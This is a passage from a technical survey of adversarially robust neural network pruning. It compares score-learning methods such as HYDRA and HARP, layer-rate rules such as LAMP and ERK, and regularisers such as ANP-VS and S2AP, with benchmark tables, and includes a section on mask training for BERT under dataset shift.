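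| Network | Sparsity | Magnitude: clean | Magnitude: robust | HYDRA: clean | HYDRA: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 78.8 | 47.7 | 80.5 | 49.5 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 76.7 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 48.7 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 63.2 | 34.1 | 73.2 | 41.7 |
| Wide ResNet-28-4 | 90% | 82.8 | 53.8 | 83.7 | 55.2 |
| Wide ResNet-28-4 | 95% | 79.3 | 48.8 | 82.7 | 54.2 |
| Wide ResNet-28-4 | 99% | 66.6 | 36.1 | 75.6 | 47.3 |

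Without pruning, robust accuracy was 51.9% for VGG-16 and 57.2% for Wide ResNet-28-4. HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning grew with sparsity, from less than two points at 90% to between 7.6 and 11.2 points at 99%. On ImageNet, the advantage was 1.8 points at 95% sparsity and 3.2 at 99%. At 99%, HYDRA's robust accuracy was 13.0%, compared with 32.0% for the unpruned network. Robust accuracy was much harder to preserve when pruning whole filters. With half of VGG-16's filters removed, it was 38.0% for HYDRA and 34.7% for magnitude pruning, and with 90% removed it was below 17% for both.

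Under AutoAttack, the unpruned VGG-16 scored 48.3% and the version pruned to 95% scored 44.8%. Each score is slightly less than four points below the corresponding PGD result, so pruning did not seem to inflate the PGD results. These numbers are all from 2020. The section on layer keep rates covers HARP and the 2025 reruns of HYDRA.

HYDRA differs from magnitude pruning both in learning its scores and in training them on attacked images. Learned scores also helped in ordinary training, without attacks. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 at 99% sparsity reached 90.4% clean accuracy with HYDRA and 86.1% with magnitude pruning. Some of the gain in robust accuracy may therefore come from learning the scores, rather than from training them on attacked images. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare scores trained on clean images with scores trained on attacked images, using the same adversarially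 trained starting network and the same fine-tuning.

### HYDRA with certified training

The scores can also be trained with other losses. Sehwag and colleagues tried three that aim for certified robustness, all with a perturbation limit of 2/255. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain both minimise an upper bound on the worst possible loss. CROWN-IBP computes this bound from ranges guaranteed to contain each unit's value, and MixTrain computes it from linear approximations of the network. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, and its certificates hold with high probability instead of certainty.

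Averaged over all networks, datasets and sparsities, HYDRA's certified accuracy was higher than magnitude pruning's by 8.8 points with MixTrain, 3.9 with smoothing and 2.0 with CROWN-IBP. The MixTrain average includes cases where magnitude pruning failed completely. On SVHN at 95% sparsity, one magnitude-pruned network's clean and certified accuracy were both 19.6%, which suggests that it gave every image the same label. HYDRA's certified accuracy was 53.7% in that case, but it also fell to 19.6% at 99% sparsity. With CROWN-IBP, the gains at 90% sparsity were at most half a point.

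### Robust subnetworks in untrained networks

Score training doesn't change the weights, so it can also show how much robustness the mask contributes by itself. Sehwag and colleagues started with a normally trained VGG-16, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and trained only a mask that removed half of its weights. Without fine-tuning, the subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy. When they started with an adversarially trained network instead, the subnetwork had 51.4%.

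Fu and colleagues kept the random starting weights. They used edge-popup with seven PGD steps per update and tested the subnetworks with 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 subnetwork with 20% of the weights came within 2.1 points of the adversarially trained full network's robust accuracy of 50.19%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, a subnetwork with a quarter of ResNet-101's weights reached 40.65%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of about the same size reached 37.09%. The subnetwork had one advantage in this comparison, because it was selected from a network about four times as large.

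Fu and colleagues describe these subnetworks as robust without any training, meaning that the weights are not trained. The scores are trained on attacked inputs, using the same kind of gradient steps that adversarial training applies to weights, so the search still takes considerable computation.

Adversarial fine-tuning changed robust accuracy by −0.22 to +3.52 points in subnetworks that kept 1% to 20% of the weights. Keeping the mask but drawing new random weights and training those gave similar or worse results at 5% to 20% density. The mask therefore depends on the random weights it was trained on. However, masks trained on an adversarially trained network were consistently the most robust. Surprisingly, masks over random weights did better than masks over ordinarily trained weights, possibly because small amounts of noise changed the ordinarily trained network's internal signals more.

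The binary networks of Liu and colleagues leave even less to the weights, which are fixed at random to +1 or −1. They pruned ResNet-34 to 99% sparsity and compared it with other methods under AutoAttack. The last column is for ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and a limit of 2/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | ImageNet100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no pruning | 80.99 | 43.26 | 53.92 |
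| Flying Bird | 79.29 | 45.86 | 37.70 |
| HYDRA | 75.31 | 42.73 | 43.18 |
| Mask over random weights (Fu and colleagues) | 65.93 | 34.95 | 17.54 |
| Mask over random ±1 weights | 76.59 | 45.06 | 33.04 |

On CIFAR-10, the mask over ±1 weights was slightly more robust than HYDRA, which trains its weights. This small lead may come from longer training, since Liu and colleagues trained their masks for 400 epochs on this dataset, while HYDRA's original schedule has 220 in total. On ImageNet100, the binary network was ten points behind HYDRA.

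Most of the binary network's lead over the method of Fu and colleagues seems to come from how the surviving connections are divided among the layers, which the next section discusses. With equal rates for every layer, its robust accuracy was 34.57%, almost the same as theirs.

A mask can do this much because there are so many to choose from. ResNet-34 has 21.3 million weights, and there are about 2 to the power of 1.7 million ways to keep 1% of them. In one pair of consecutive layers, the chosen masks removed 40% of the channels entirely, and the channels missing from the first layer's output largely matched those missing from the second layer's input. Random pruning at the same sparsity would almost never remove a whole channel.

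These results fit with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that it made little difference whether a magnitude mask came from ordinary or adversarial training if the masked network was then trained adversarially. When the weights cannot change, all of the robustness has to come from the mask, so the loss used to choose it matters a great deal. Adversarial fine-tuning can compensate for a poor mask, although HYDRA's results at 99% sparsity suggest that it cannot do so fully when very few connections are left.

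### Mask training for shifted text

Score training can also target shifted data. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) tested this on BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, pairs that share many words are usually labelled as implications, so a model can do well by counting shared words. This shortcut fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which share every word although neither implies the other. In the HANS test set, shared words no longer predict the answer. The other two tasks, recognising duplicate questions and checking claims against evidence, had similar test sets.

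They compared mask training with magnitude pruning done over several rounds. Mask training froze the weights and used the straight-through estimator to train scores that were initially based on magnitude, while magnitude pruning retrained the remaining weights after each round. Up to 70% sparsity, both methods kept at least 95% of the full model's performance on ordinary test data. Mask training generally did better, even though it could not adjust the weights.

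The choice of loss also made a difference. With the ordinary loss, pruning gave a small improvement on the shifted test sets for sentence pairs and duplicate questions. A debiasing loss called product of experts gave a larger one, at a slight cost on ordinary test data. It uses a simple second model that sees only the shortcut, such as the number of shared words. If $p_j$ is the main model's probability for class $j$, $b_j$ is the second model's and $c$ is the correct class, the loss is

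$$L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}.$$

Suppose there are two classes and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the ordinary loss is 0.69. If the shortcut model gives the correct class 0.9, the debiasing loss is 0.11. If it gives the correct class 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The examples where the shortcut fails therefore influence the mask most.

Using the debiasing loss only to choose the mask worked about as well as also using it to train the full model beforehand. A biased model therefore already contains a less biased subnetwork, much as an ordinarily trained VGG-16 contains a robust one. For most subnetworks, fine-tuning with the debiasing loss gave clearly better results on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning, even when the mask had already been chosen with the debiasing loss.

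Liu and colleagues also trained masks on examples from the shifted data. Accuracy on HANS was almost 100% at sparsities from 20% to 70%. This is an upper limit, since people who prune a model usually don't have examples of the shifted data it will be used on. At 90% sparsity, masks trained with a fixed sparsity performed poorly, and raising the sparsity gradually from 70% to 90% during training helped. On the shifted test set for duplicate questions, performance sometimes rose at high sparsity while performance on ordinary data collapsed. These increases are not evidence of robustness, because the shifted test set has unbalanced classes and even random guessing can beat a biased model on it.

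### The costs of attacked training

With ten PGD steps, each score update needs about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one for clean score training. But in HYDRA, score training took only 20 epochs, while pretraining and fine-tuning, which also need attacks, together took 200. Training the scores on clean images would therefore have saved only about 8% of the training computation. A mask over random weights needs no pretraining or fine-tuning, so score training accounts for all of the training computation.

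One-step attacks need less computation than multi-step attacks. In *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues use a one-step attack to update the weights and the mask together, which avoids separate pretraining and pruning stages. For their binary networks, Liu and colleagues replaced ten-step PGD with a one-step attack that reused earlier perturbations. This raised clean accuracy from 76.59% to 81.63% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.06% to 40.77%. With ResNet-18, the drop under AutoAttack was larger, from 39.65% to 30.86%.

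Scores trained against one attack may protect poorly against others. Fu and colleagues trained with a limit on the change to each pixel and tested with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change. With that length limited to 2, the fully trained WideResNet-32 had 34.66% robust accuracy, while a subnetwork with 5% of the random weights had 45.96%. Training only the mask seems to have reduced overfitting to the training attack, possibly because a mask has less freedom than a full set of weights. For ResNet-18, the difference was only about three points.

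Finally, robust training lowers clean accuracy, and the loss grows as the network gets sparser. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with HYDRA, clean accuracy was:

| Sparsity | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1 | 82.7 | 12.4 |
| 95% | 94.6 | 78.9 | 15.7 |
| 99% | 90.4 | 73.2 | 17.2 |

Lowering $\beta$ should recover some clean accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues used a similar mixture in their MixTrain experiments, with a fixed setting of 0.8 to balance the ordinary and certified losses. A suitable value depends on how much clean accuracy the application can give up, and we can choose it by measuring accuracy on clean and attacked held-out images after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning should use a similar balance so that the weights are trained for the objective used to choose the mask.

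## Setting the keep rate of each layer

A pruned network depends on how many connections survive in each layer, as well as on which ones. If a unit has $n$ inputs and pruning keeps each one independently with probability $p$, the unit loses all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 64$, this is 3.8% when $p = 0.05$ and 52.6% when $p = 0.01$, so reducing the layer's keep rate from 5% to 1% disconnects about half of its units. Two networks with the same global sparsity can differ greatly if only one of them has such a layer.

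### Layer collapse

Pruning every layer at the same keep rate puts small layers most at risk. In the VGG-16 used for CIFAR-10, the first layer has 1,728 weights in 64 filters, while each of the largest convolutional layers has 2.36 million weights. If every layer loses 99% of its weights, the first layer keeps 17, so at least 47 of its filters have none left. Each of the largest layers still keeps about 23,600. Leaving the first layer unpruned would add 1,711 weights to the pruned network, about 7% of what one of the largest layers keeps.

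Layer collapse occurs when pruning removes so much of one layer that almost no signal gets through. Zhao and Wressnegger (2023), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, found an example with BCS-P, a method that samples connections during adversarial training. At 99.9% sparsity, it kept two weights in VGG-16's first layer, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing. When they started BCS-P with layer rates from LAMP, a formula explained below, the network reached 43.77% clean accuracy and 30.34% accuracy under PGD at the same global sparsity.

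### Rates based on layer size

The simplest rule gives every layer the same keep rate. Liu and colleagues, in their work on binary networks, compared it with keeping the same number of connections in every layer. They proved that equal rates allow the most masks and that equal numbers give the most paths from input to output. The number of paths grows with the product of the layers' connection counts. If two layers keep 20 connections in total, the product is 100 when each keeps 10, but 36 when they keep 2 and 18.

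Equal rates leave small layers with very few connections at high sparsity. Adding or removing a single one then changes the output a lot, which makes edge-popup unstable, especially on attacked images. Equal numbers can leave small layers completely unpruned at low sparsity. That is a problem for these binary networks, because their weights are random and only pruning can adapt them. The compromise of Liu and colleagues keeps

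$$m_l = c\, D_l^{\,a}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

of the $D_l$ connections in layer $l$, where $c$ sets the global sparsity. Equal rates correspond to $a = 1$ and equal numbers to $a = 0$. Suppose two layers have 1,000 and 100,000 connections, and the network may keep 1% of the total, or 1,010. Equal rates keep 10 and 1,000, equal numbers keep 505 each, and $a = 0.5$ keeps 92 and 918. Higher sparsity calls for a smaller $a$. At 99% sparsity, this compromise gave the binary ResNet-34 in the previous section its ten-point advantage over equal rates.

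Erdős–Rényi-kernel (ERK) rates depend on the shape of a layer as well as its size. For a convolutional layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $n_{\text{out}}$ output channels and filters of $k_w$ by $k_h$ weights, the keep rate is

$$\bar p^{(l)} = \min\left\{1,\ c\, \frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + k_w + k_h}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}\, k_w\, k_h}\right\}.$$

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues state the rule in terms of sparsity, using one minus this fraction. In VGG-16, the fraction is 0.0422 for the first layer and 0.000437 for the largest ones, so if the largest layers keep 1% of their weights, the first layer keeps 97%. The rule needs neither data nor trained weights. Uniform+, an even simpler rule, prunes most layers equally but leaves the first convolutional layer unpruned and keeps at least 20% of the last layer's weights.

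Protecting the early layers from pruning increases computation. On a 32-by-32 image, VGG-16 uses each weight of its first layer at 1,024 positions and each weight of its last convolutional layers at only four. Two pruned networks with the same number of remaining weights can therefore differ greatly in speed, even on hardware that handles scattered zeros well.

### How LAMP changes a global threshold

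A single magnitude threshold for the whole network also sets each layer's keep rate, but that rate then depends on the scale of the layer's weights, which can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged but changes which weights fall below the threshold.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-Adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-Based Pruning*, remove this dependence. Their LAMP score divides each squared weight by the sum of all squared weights in its layer that are at least as large:

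$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} w_v^2},$$

where the weights of the layer are in ascending order of magnitude. LAMP then removes the connections with the lowest scores across the whole network. Within a layer, the order is the same as for magnitude pruning, so the formula affects only how many connections each layer keeps.

The two layers from the magnitude section show the difference. At 50% sparsity, a global magnitude threshold removed the second layer entirely.

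| | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: weight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| First layer: LAMP score | 1 | 0.441 | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| Second layer: weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second layer: LAMP score | 1 | 0.308 | 0.071 | 0.018 |

The weight 0.2, for example, scores $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.308$. The four highest scores belong to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so each layer keeps two connections. With a budget of three, LAMP also drops 0.2.

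The largest weight in every layer has a score of 1, the highest possible, so LAMP always keeps at least one connection per layer. One connection would be of little use, but LAMP usually keeps more. If all the weights in a layer are equally large, their scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A threshold of 0.001 then keeps 1,000 connections, whether the layer has 2,000 or two million. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues found that LAMP keeps similar numbers of connections in all layers at extreme sparsity.

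They derived the score from a bound on how much pruning one layer can change the output for any input of length at most 1:

$$\|f(x) - \tilde f(x)\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{\|W^{(i)} - \tilde W^{(i)}\|_F}{\|W^{(i)}\|_F}\, \prod_j \|W^{(j)}\|_F.$$

Here $W^{(i)}$ and $\tilde W^{(i)}$ are the layer's weights before and after the removal, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The product is the same whichever connection we remove next, so the choice depends only on the fraction. If we remove one connection at a time, the square of this fraction is the LAMP score.

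When VGG-16 was pruned to 3.52% of its weights on CIFAR-10, LAMP kept about 79% of the first layer and 62% of the last, while ERK pruned neither. A global magnitude threshold also protected the last layer but quickly pruned the first. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, LAMP reached 88.1% accuracy with 1.44% of the weights, compared with 77.8% for ERK. These experiments measured only clean accuracy.

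### How HARP learns the rates

HARP, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, learns the layer rates and the scores together on attacked images. Each layer has one additional trainable number $r_l$, which sets its keep rate:

$$\bar p^{(l)} = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\, \sigma(r_l).$$

The mask keeps this fraction of the layer's connections, choosing those with the highest scores. The lower limit $p_{\min}$ is $0.1\,\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the target density of the whole network. This limit is meant to stop pruning from removing a whole layer, but it is too low to protect a small one. At 99.9% sparsity, it is 0.01%, which is less than one of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's first layer, so a small layer survives only if keeping it lowers the robust loss.

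Without a penalty, training could simply raise every rate. HARP therefore minimises

$$L_{\text{robust}} + \gamma \max\left\{\frac{K}{\kappa D} - 1,\ 0\right\},$$

where $K$ is the number of connections the network currently keeps and $D$ is the total number. With a target density of 1%, the second factor is 9 when the network keeps 10% of its connections, 1 when it keeps 2%, and 0 when it keeps 1% or less. There is no reward for pruning beyond the target.

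The straight-through estimator supplies the gradients for both scores and rates. For a rate, it adds up the mask gradients of all connections in the layer and multiplies the sum by the slope of the keep-rate formula. This estimate is rough because the sum covers the whole layer, while raising the rate slightly restores only the highest-ranked removed connections.

To prune VGG-16 to 99% sparsity, HARP starts with a keep rate of 10% in every layer and a small $\gamma$, so the first epochs mainly reduce the robust loss. It then raises $\gamma$ in steps of 0.01 until the network reaches the target, at $\gamma = 0.11$. For the rest of the 20 pruning epochs, $\gamma$ stays fixed while the scores and rates continue to adapt. Fine-tuning takes another 100 epochs. At 99.9% sparsity, VGG-16 never reached the target with $\gamma$ steps of 0.001, and steps of 1.0 limited its accuracy.

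On VGG-16, HARP learned to prune the middle layers heavily and to preserve the first six layers and the last one, while LAMP kept more connections in the middle. Starting HARP from ERK or LAMP rates instead of equal rates changed the final robust accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points, but HYDRA's starting scores made a difference of several points.

### Separating the effect of rates from the effect of scores

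Zhao and Wressnegger also trained HARP with one of its two components switched off. In the rates-only version, the scores stayed at their initial values, which follow weight magnitude. In the scores-only version, every layer had the same rate. The results are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD:

| Network and sparsity | Rates only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 46.64 | 43.69 | 50.36 |
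| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 27.54 | 35.92 | 39.39 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 46.74 | 39.80 | 48.71 |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | 28.02 | 34.03 | 37.36 |

Learning each layer's keep rate helped more than learning the scores at 99% sparsity, but less at 99.9%. Learning both worked best in every case.

In a second experiment, they kept HYDRA's score training but replaced its equal rates with those of ERK or LAMP:

| Network and sparsity | HYDRA, equal rates | HYDRA with ERK | HYDRA with LAMP | HARP |
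|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 45.84 | 49.17 | 50.07 | 50.36 |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 26.08 | 35.09 | 35.91 | 39.39 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 41.47 | 45.05 | 47.96 | 48.71 |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | 20.99 | 34.32 | 36.01 | 37.36 |

At 99% sparsity, LAMP provided most of the benefit of HARP's learned rates with a formula that requires only sorting the weights. It closed 4.2 points of the 4.5-point gap between HYDRA and HARP on ResNet-18, and 6.5 points of the 7.2-point gap on VGG-16.

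The results at 99.9% sparsity are harder to interpret because HYDRA and the scores-only version of HARP both learn scores with equal layer rates, yet they reached 26.08% and 35.92% on ResNet-18. Something other than the layer rates must have caused this difference. LAMP's large gain over plain HYDRA may therefore come partly from correcting a weakness specific to HYDRA's training at this sparsity.

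Neither the ERK nor the LAMP formula improved HYDRA's robust accuracy on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, HYDRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.76% with equal rates, 17.42% with ERK and 16.95% with LAMP, while HARP reached 22.57%. At 99% sparsity, the corresponding figures were 10.01%, 8.64%, 7.78% and 11.24%. HARP kept more of the early layers and the last layer than either formula did.

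The last layer may be part of the reason. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this layer is large and ERK prunes it, whereas on CIFAR-10 it is small enough for ERK to leave whole. In their study of random pruning, Liu and colleagues varied the sparsity of the last layer in a Wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet while keeping the total number of weights fixed. Accuracy rose steadily as they pruned this layer less.

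### The 2025 reruns of HARP and HYDRA

*S2AP* reran both methods without modification as baselines for its own. Both used the TRADES loss, with 100 epochs of pretraining, 20 of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, were:

| Sparsity | HARP: clean | HARP: robust | HYDRA: clean | HYDRA: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.26 | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 80.73 | 47.55 ± 0.81 |
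| 90% | 81.62 | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 80.85 | 46.76 ± 1.34 |
| 95% | 82.88 | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 80.83 | 42.95 ± 1.38 |
| 99% | 80.72 | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 80.51 | 36.10 ± 1.41 |

HARP's lead over HYDRA in robust accuracy grew from 1.3 points at 80% sparsity to 6.1 points at 99%. The 1.3-point lead was not much larger than the spread between HYDRA's runs. Clean accuracy barely changed for either method. On VGG-16, the lead in robust accuracy grew from 0.6 to 8.1 points.

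HARP and HYDRA differ in their pruning schedules as well as their layer rates. Zhao and Wressnegger describe HYDRA as pruning every layer at the same rate. HYDRA also trains its scores at the final sparsity from the start, while HARP approaches its target gradually. The experiment with LAMP rates suggests that the layer rates account for most of the gap between the two methods at 99%.

The gap also depends on who runs the comparison. With the same network, training loss, sparsity and attack, Zhao and Wressnegger measured robust accuracy of 45.53% for HARP and 41.99% for HYDRA, a difference of 3.5 points. HYDRA's clean accuracy in their run was 75.07%, lower than in the 2025 rerun, while its robust accuracy was higher. The two reruns therefore seem to have balanced clean and robust accuracy differently.

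### Random masks with chosen layer rates

Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how well pruning works when only the layer rates are chosen and the mask is otherwise random. They fixed the rates before training, drew a random mask within each layer and trained the remaining weights from scratch. They took some rates from ERK and others from SNIP, keeping SNIP's layer rates but drawing new positions for the connections.

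On CIFAR-10, small networks such as ResNet-20 lost accuracy even at 10% or 20% sparsity, while ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 matched their dense versions at 60% to 70%. Random masks with ERK rates outperformed SNIP's choice of connections. In the largest networks, equal rates worked about as well as unequal ones, so choosing the rates carefully matters most when the network has little spare capacity.

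On ImageNet, a Wide ResNet-50 pruned randomly with SNIP's keep rates was about two points more accurate than a dense ResNet-50 with the same number of weights, but it needed twice as much computation.

Moderate random pruning also made ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 more accurate under a one-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Liu and colleagues suggest that sparsity reduces overfitting in large networks. The accuracy gain is weak evidence of robustness because they used ordinary training and did not test a multi-step attack such as PGD. In HYDRA's experiments, PGD completely defeated the normally trained VGG-16.

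Large networks pruned to 20% of their weights recognised unfamiliar images, taken from a different dataset, as well as the unpruned networks did. This ability is useful, but it is different from classifying shifted images correctly.

### Does the choice of connections matter after fine-tuning?

If random masks can work well, the criterion for choosing connections may matter less than the layer rates and the training that follows. In *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) apply this argument to pruning whole channels. Their method measures each layer's sensitivity by changing its weights in the direction that raises the loss on attacked images, within a limit proportional to the size of the weights, and recording the increase in loss. It removes more channels from layers where the increase is small.

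The comparison covered three criteria: magnitude, LAMP and a Taylor criterion, which uses gradients to estimate how removing a channel would change the loss. On CIFAR-10, with about half of ResNet-18's computation removed, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 47.96% and 48.78% for all three. For VGG-16, the range was 53.24% to 55.39%. The choice of fine-tuning loss made a much larger difference. With about three quarters of ResNet-18's computation removed, robust accuracy was 51.95% after fine-tuning with TRADES but 30.45% with PGD training.

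The adaptive layer ratios helped less than adversarial fine-tuning did. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 pruned with the Taylor criterion had 7.46% accuracy under PGD attack after ordinary fine-tuning. Simple adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 21.30%. The full method with adaptive ratios reached 25.26%, though it removed slightly less computation. At a higher pruning level, it beat simple adversarial fine-tuning by only 1.5 points.

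The comparison warrants caution for two reasons. First, the dense ResNet-18 had only 10.96% robust accuracy, so pruning could remove little robustness, and almost all the robustness of the pruned networks had to come from fine-tuning. This biases the comparison towards finding that the criterion hardly matters. Second, the VGG-16 results are unusually high. An unpruned VGG-16 that Zhao and Wressnegger trained with TRADES scored 45.09% under AutoAttack, ten points below the best pruned network of Bai and colleagues.

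The experiments also covered only fixed criteria at moderate pruning levels, and the results differ for learned scores at high sparsity. With equal layer rates for both methods, HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning was much larger at 99% sparsity than at 90% (see the previous section). In HARP, adding learned scores to learned rates gained 3.7 points for ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity and 11.9 points at 99.9%.

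Part of HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning may exist only because equal rates are a poor choice at high sparsity. A fairer test gives both methods good layer rates. Zhao and Wressnegger did this for ordinary training, using LAMP rates for both magnitude pruning and HYDRA. The clean accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Sparsity | Magnitude with LAMP rates | Learned scores with LAMP rates | Learned scores with equal rates |
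|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.09 | 95.10 | 94.86 |
| 99% | 93.63 | 94.53 | 83.56 |
| 99.9% | 78.26 | 86.27 | 25.66 |

At 90% sparsity, the choice of connections made no difference. At 99%, it added less than one point, while good layer rates added eleven. Learned scores added a substantial gain, eight points, only at 99.9%. Under attack, they seem to matter at lower sparsities than without an attack, since they added 3.7 points in HARP at 99%. For a robust network at around 90% sparsity, fine-tuning is therefore probably a better use of effort than learning scores. At 99% and above, good layer rates are the first priority, and learned scores are worth the additional training.

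## Adding regularisers to the score objective

The robust score objective judges a mask only by its loss on attacked training images. Many masks can have almost the same loss on those images and still behave differently on new ones. A regulariser adds a preference that decides between them. As a penalty $R$ with strength $\lambda$, it changes the objective to

$$\min_s\ \hat L(s) + \lambda R(s),$$

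where $\hat L(s)$ is the robust loss under the mask that the scores $s$ produce. HARP's penalty on exceeding the target density has this form. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, use a similar objective to select input features instead of weights, adding a sparsity penalty to a mixture of clean and attacked losses.

Density penalties control a network's size, whereas the three regularisers below are meant to make it robust. Each rests on an assumption about which masks will do well on new inputs. One favours hidden features that barely change under attack, another favours scores whose mask still performs well after small changes, and the last favours connections that are useful across several kinds of training data.

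### Penalising movement in the hidden features

An attack changes each pixel only slightly, but the change can grow from layer to layer until the network picks another class. In 2020, Madaan, Shin and Hwang, in *ANP VS*, proposed adversarial neural pruning with vulnerability suppression, which penalises this growth inside the network. They call a hidden feature vulnerable if an attack moves its value a long way. If $h_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ on image $x$, and $x'$ is the attacked image, a simplified form of the penalty is

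$$V = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\big|h_k(x') - h_k(x)\big|,$$

the average movement over all $H$ hidden features.

The mask keeps or removes whole features, each with its own learned keep probability. For every batch, PGD attacks the images and the network processes both the clean and attacked versions. Training then adjusts the weights and keep probabilities to lower the adversarial loss plus $\lambda V$. If a feature changes a lot under attack and contributes little to the right answer, removing it lowers this sum, so its keep probability falls. Both versions of an image should pass through the same sampled mask, because otherwise $V$ would also include differences between masks.

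In the classifier with connections A, B and C, an attack that lowers every input by 0.3 moves the weighted sum by 1.2 if only A survives, by 0.9 if only B does and by 0.3 if only C does. On the clean image, the loss is 0.263 for B and 0.313 for C. Adding $\lambda$ times the movement to the loss switches the choice from B to C once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.083. However, removing all three connections gives no movement and a loss of 0.693. When the loss is measured on attacked inputs, this option has a lower total than C once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.97.

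Madaan and colleagues tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of PGD and a limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Method | Sparsity | Clean | PGD | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 92.76 | 13.79 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary training, learned mask | 75.92% | 92.91 | 14.30 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial training | 0% | 87.50 | 49.85 | 0.050 |
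| TRADES | 0% | 80.33 | 52.08 | 0.045 |
| ADMM, an earlier robust pruning method | 75.00% | 78.15 | 47.37 | 0.034 |
| Vulnerability suppression | 76.53% | 88.18 | 56.21 | 0.019 |

The pruned network was more accurate than the adversarially trained full network on both clean and attacked images, and used 12% of the memory. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under PGD attack was 22.35%, compared with 19.07% for the adversarially trained network.

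These figures are mainly of historical interest because the attack was probably too weak to give a tight upper bound. It left the normally trained VGG-16 with 13.79% accuracy, whereas the PGD attack in HYDRA's experiments reduced a normally trained VGG-16 to 0%.

The table also gives reason to doubt that low vulnerability makes a network robust. Pruning the normally trained network halved its vulnerability but added only half a point of accuracy under attack. ADMM had lower vulnerability than plain adversarial training but was less accurate under attack. One explanation is that $V$ depends on the scale of the features. This scale, like that of a layer's weights, can change without affecting the network's output, so training can lower the penalty just by shrinking the features. Dividing each feature's movement by its typical size on clean images would prevent this.

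### Minimising the loss at the worst nearby scores

With top-k selection, a tiny change to two scores near the cutoff can swap one connection for another. If that swap raises the robust loss a lot, the quality of the mask depends on small accidents of training. *S2AP* addresses this by training the scores on the worst loss within a small distance of their current values:

$$\min_s\ \max_{\|\Delta_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\|}\ \hat L(s + \Delta).$$

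Here $\Delta_l$ is the change to the scores of layer $l$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length. The bound is relative because typical scores differ greatly between layers, so a fixed bound could be negligible in one layer and enormous in another.

Each training step begins as usual with a PGD attack on the images, using the current pruned network. S2AP then moves the scores one step in the direction that raises the robust loss, and shortens this change in any layer where it exceeds the bound. It computes the score gradient at these worse scores, updates the scores with that gradient and removes the temporary change. S2AP starts after five epochs of ordinary score training and runs for the remaining fifteen. It returns the mask from the scores with the lowest robust loss.

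Suppose the mask can keep only one of A, B and C, whose scores are 0.4995, 0.5 and 0.3. It keeps B, with a loss under attack of 0.554. At $\gamma = 0.001$, the scores can change by a vector of length about 0.0008, which is enough to lift A above B and raise the loss to 0.913. S2AP computes its update from this swap, which ordinary score training does not take into account. If B led A by 0.1, the same $\gamma$ would not change the mask.

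In a large layer, even a small $\gamma$ allows substantial changes to individual scores. The largest layers of VGG-16 have 2.36 million scores, so at $\gamma = 0.001$ the permitted change has a length of about 1.5 times a typical score. This changes every score by only 0.1% if it is spread evenly, but it can move a few connections a long way up or down the ranking if it is concentrated on them.

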